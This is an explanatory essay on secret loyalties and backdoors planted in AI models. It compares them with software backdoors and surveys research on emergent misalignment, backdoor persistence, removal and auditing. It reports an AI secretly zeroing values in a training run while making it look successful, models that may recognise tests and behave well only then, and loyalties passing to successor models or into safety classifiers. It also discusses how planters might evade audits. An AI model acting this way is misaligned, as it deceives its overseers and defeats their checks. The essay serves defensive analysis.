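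For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not occur when they trained models on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it. They suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers causes the effect.

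If an insider planted a backdoor to make a model quietly slip flaws into one customer's code, and the model also praised the Nazis, the insider would count that as a failure because the developer would soon investigate.

By contrast, Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalty hardly spread, and their training data probably explains much of the difference. It included examples of the assistant refusing to go along with the user when the conversation was about another politician or lacked the extreme views. When they left these examples out, the 7-billion-parameter model acted on its loyalty in 22% of conversations that lacked the right conditions, up from 1.5%. It also did so in 19% of conversations about other politicians, up from none, mainly when the politician resembled the principal. The 19% figure may really be nearer 13%, because the AI judge that counted these cases tended to flag too many.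 Even the fixed-phrase backdoor misfired on 21% of other inputs at one point in training, before the rate fell to 1%.

A careful planter can therefore stop a loyalty from spreading in the directions they think to test. Banerjee cites this experiment and *Phantom Transfer* as evidence that unwanted spread is unlikely to deter planters. That seems reasonable for narrow loyalties but less convincing for broad ones, because *Phantom Transfer* mostly measured which favourites a model named, and a planter can't write counter-examples for every situation in which a broadly loyal model should behave normally. A trigger can also hide the spread. Betley and colleagues trained some models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger.

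Nobody can reliably predict how far the effects of a dataset will spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. A planter who expected some spread still wouldn't know what form it would take.

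The same puzzle arises with harmless behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When every training answer included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised the figure, to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this.

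Sometimes a planted behaviour barely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models from Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench collection. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to bring it out, and showed it much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, but the thresholds were fairly strict, so some of the other six may have had a weaker version of the behaviour.

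This unpredictability mostly helps the defender, especially against an attacker who gets only one attempt. An employee who slips examples into a company's data can't see the result until the company has trained the model, but an attacker with their own chips and a similar model can practise first.

### What later training wears away

The XZ Utils backdoor was still unchanged in a dozen public Debian images more than a year after its discovery. A model's weights, however, change with every round of training, and AI companies often continue training after release. Banerjee argues that someone who plants a loyalty in a model would therefore also have to train the model to preserve it, for example by behaving as if a correction had worked.

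De la Fuente and Conmy showed that later training can easily undo earlier training. They studied a model that had learned to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. Further training on harmless, unrelated material could erase this effect without reducing the model's abilities. The effect lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy.

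Behaviour from pre-training seems to last longer. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted at that stage survived a clean post-training process that used three methods. These backdoors produced fixed strings of text, and nobody knows whether more complicated behaviour would last as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence that it could. In that study, general tendencies towards good or bad behaviour persisted through post-training and then through further training on multiple-choice questions and programming. These tendencies resemble loyalty more than fixed strings do, although they favoured no particular party.

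A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing what it is. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a two-step method on an 8-billion-parameter model that could use tools, for example to send email or transfer money:

1. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger.
2. The defender trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears, hoping that this will remove the unknown backdoor too.

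In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others changed so that the attacker's trigger activated the defender's payload. The second step removed nearly all of those that remained. When attackers planted up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%. Even after a successful removal, the researchers could find traces of the old trigger in the model's internal activity. A company that tried this method on a suspect model would not know whether it had removed a loyalty, missed one or started with a clean model.

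Apparent cures can also be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to reverse emergent misalignment. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of this rapid recovery disappeared.

Further training can erode a loyalty planted in a model. This helps the defender most when someone plants the loyalty during post-training and colleagues then continue to train the model. It offers much less protection against poisoned pre-training data.

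### Questioning a model that may recognise a test

An auditor can test a model in a way that is impossible with a human spy, by asking the same question a thousand times, or changing one word and asking again, without the model retaining any memory of earlier attempts.

Asking a model directly sometimes reveals what it has hidden. In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on AI research that it objected to. The researchers wanted to remove certain patterns from another model's internal activity. Gemini secretly replaced the numbers describing those patterns with zeros and let the run appear successful, but admitted the change when asked. However, Gemini had no planted loyalty to protect, and Lamerton and Roger's loyal models admitted nothing until the auditor named the politician.

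A model may also recognise a test and behave well during it, as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's engineers had to choose the signs of a test in advance, such as a steering wheel that nobody turned, but a capable model could notice signs that whoever planted the backdoor never thought of, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* identifies this as a general problem for behavioural tests.

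Research from 2026 shows that a model can pass a test and still misbehave elsewhere. Domingues and colleagues describe treatments for emergent misalignment after which models passed standard tests but were still misaligned in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues found that their models gave more misaligned answers when a question resembled the training data, for example by asking for the answer as Python code. The test questions may have lacked whatever brought out the behaviour, so neither result shows that a model recognised a test. An auditor would see the same clean result with either explanation.

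Repetition can make up for some of this. Suppose a loyal model acts on its loyalty in 5% of suitable conversations. An auditor who runs 100 such conversations has a 99% chance of seeing this at least once. If the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 39%, but running 1,000 conversations raises it to 99% again. If the model recognises 99.9% of tests, even 1,000 conversations give only a 5% chance. These figures assume that the model's mistakes are independent. If it has learned to recognise the style of one auditing tool, more conversations from that tool may not help.

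Caution also works against the planter, because a model that mistakes real work for a test does nothing for its principal. But as models get better at telling tests from real work, the advantage will probably shift towards the planter.

### Loyalties that pass to the next model

Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor by recognising one particular program and inserting a fixed piece of code. A loyal model that helped to build its successor could choose its own method. Kwon lists four routes:

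- the successor's training data
- decisions about its design and development
- direct changes to its weights or checkpoints
- the prompts, constitutions and training rewards that shape its behaviour

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows one way a model could influence its successor through training data. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make it misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A model might also influence its successor more directly, through something like Gemini's secret change to a training run. Neither experiment involved a loyalty, and the misaligned GPT-4.1 wasn't trying to influence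 a successor.

If AI models pass a planted loyalty on to their successors, a single act could give the planter lasting influence. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe loyalties passing from one generation to the next until loyal systems work inside institutions such as the military. But a trained loyalty may not copy as reliably as Thompson's code. A loyalty with a 90% chance of surviving each new generation would have a 59% chance of lasting through five.

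A loyal model could help its principal in many ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by influencing how developers build the next model. Defenders can also monitor that influence much more easily than everything the model writes. Kwon warns, however, that the AI models doing the monitoring may be compromised too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens other models' conversations. The classifier lost so little of its general reliability that testers might have missed the change.

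### Planters who run the company

Crypto AG and Volkswagen planted hidden functions in their own products, so there is precedent for people at the top doing this. Volkswagen's supervisors relied on engineers to write and adjust the software, and any of them could have revealed it. An AI company's leader might need fewer accomplices. Banerjee expects someone planting a loyalty in a model to give most of the work to an AI research agent inside the company.

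The possibility that a leader plants the backdoor is the difference between software and AI that helps the planter most, partly because a leader could take away several of the defender's advantages. Unpredictable training matters less to a leader who can practise on the company's chips. Later training is less of a threat to someone who decides what it will be, and a leader who knows the audit plans can prepare the model for them. Outsiders could still test the finished product, as the West Virginia researchers did with Volkswagen's cars, but Forethought expects detection to be especially difficult when an AI project is technically far ahead of its overseers.

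### Banerjee's five reasons

In their research agenda, Kwon and nine co-authors, including Davidson and Banerjee, consider existing defences insufficient but the problem tractable. Kwon's earlier post adopts a distinction of Davidson's that explains how both can be true. Defenders who can inspect all the training data are in a fairly good position, while those who have only the finished model are in a much worse one. Kwon thinks most leading AI companies are currently closer to the worse position.

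In a separate May 2026 essay, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, by which he means harmful goals that emerge from training without anyone planting them. The table lists his five reasons.

| Advantage against a secret loyalty | Why it is missing for misalignment |
|---|---|
| Defenders can copy the planter's method and study the traces it leaves | Nobody used a method that defenders could copy |
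| The planter has to give an AI agent instructions, which others can monitor | Nobody gives any instructions |
| Different companies' models are unlikely to share a loyalty | If the problem is hard, every company may fail at once |
| Catching a planter can stop that person from trying again | The next training run can go wrong for the same reasons |
| There are few plausible principals | An accidental goal could be almost anything |

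Banerjee does not compare secret loyalties with software backdoors, and most of his reasons give AI defenders no advantage over software defenders. Software defenders also study attackers' methods, and by the day the XZ Utils backdoor was announced, someone had written a script to detect it. Banerjee himself calls defenders' ability to copy the attacker's method a weak reason, and copying may work less well for AI. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily researchers can read a planted behaviour from a model's internal activity depends strongly on the training method used to plant it, so defenders who guess the wrong method may look for the wrong traces.

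Checking one company's model with another's resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, but Wheeler's method gives a clearer answer. Catching the person who planted a backdoor would help with software as well as AI models, but nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan or the person behind the 2003 Linux change. An AI company could identify an insider more easily. A state that had sent the insider would face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions, according to Banerjee and Aarne, but it could then send someone else.

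Monitoring the instructions that an insider gives an AI agent would offer a chance to detect a backdoor that was missing in the older cases, where one person could write a backdoor without telling anyone. But monitoring would work equally well against a programmer who asks an agent to write an ordinary software backdoor. It would fail against someone who used their own computers, and perhaps against a leader who controlled the company's logs.

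The short list of possible principals is the strongest reason to think a loyalty in an AI model is easier to search for than a software backdoor. Auditors can look for a loyalty by testing the model with the name of each possible principal. This doesn't work on a software backdoor, because its password gives no hint of who benefits from it. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems. At 20 conversations per name, testing 25 names in one situation takes 500 conversations, and testing 2,000 takes 40,000. If the test wrongly flags 1% of names, a list of 2,000 will also produce about 20 false suspects.

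A name alone may not be enough, since Lamerton and Roger's auditing agent also needed information about the situation. Trying names should work best against a broad loyalty, which would appear in many situations, and worst against a narrow one that needs a password.
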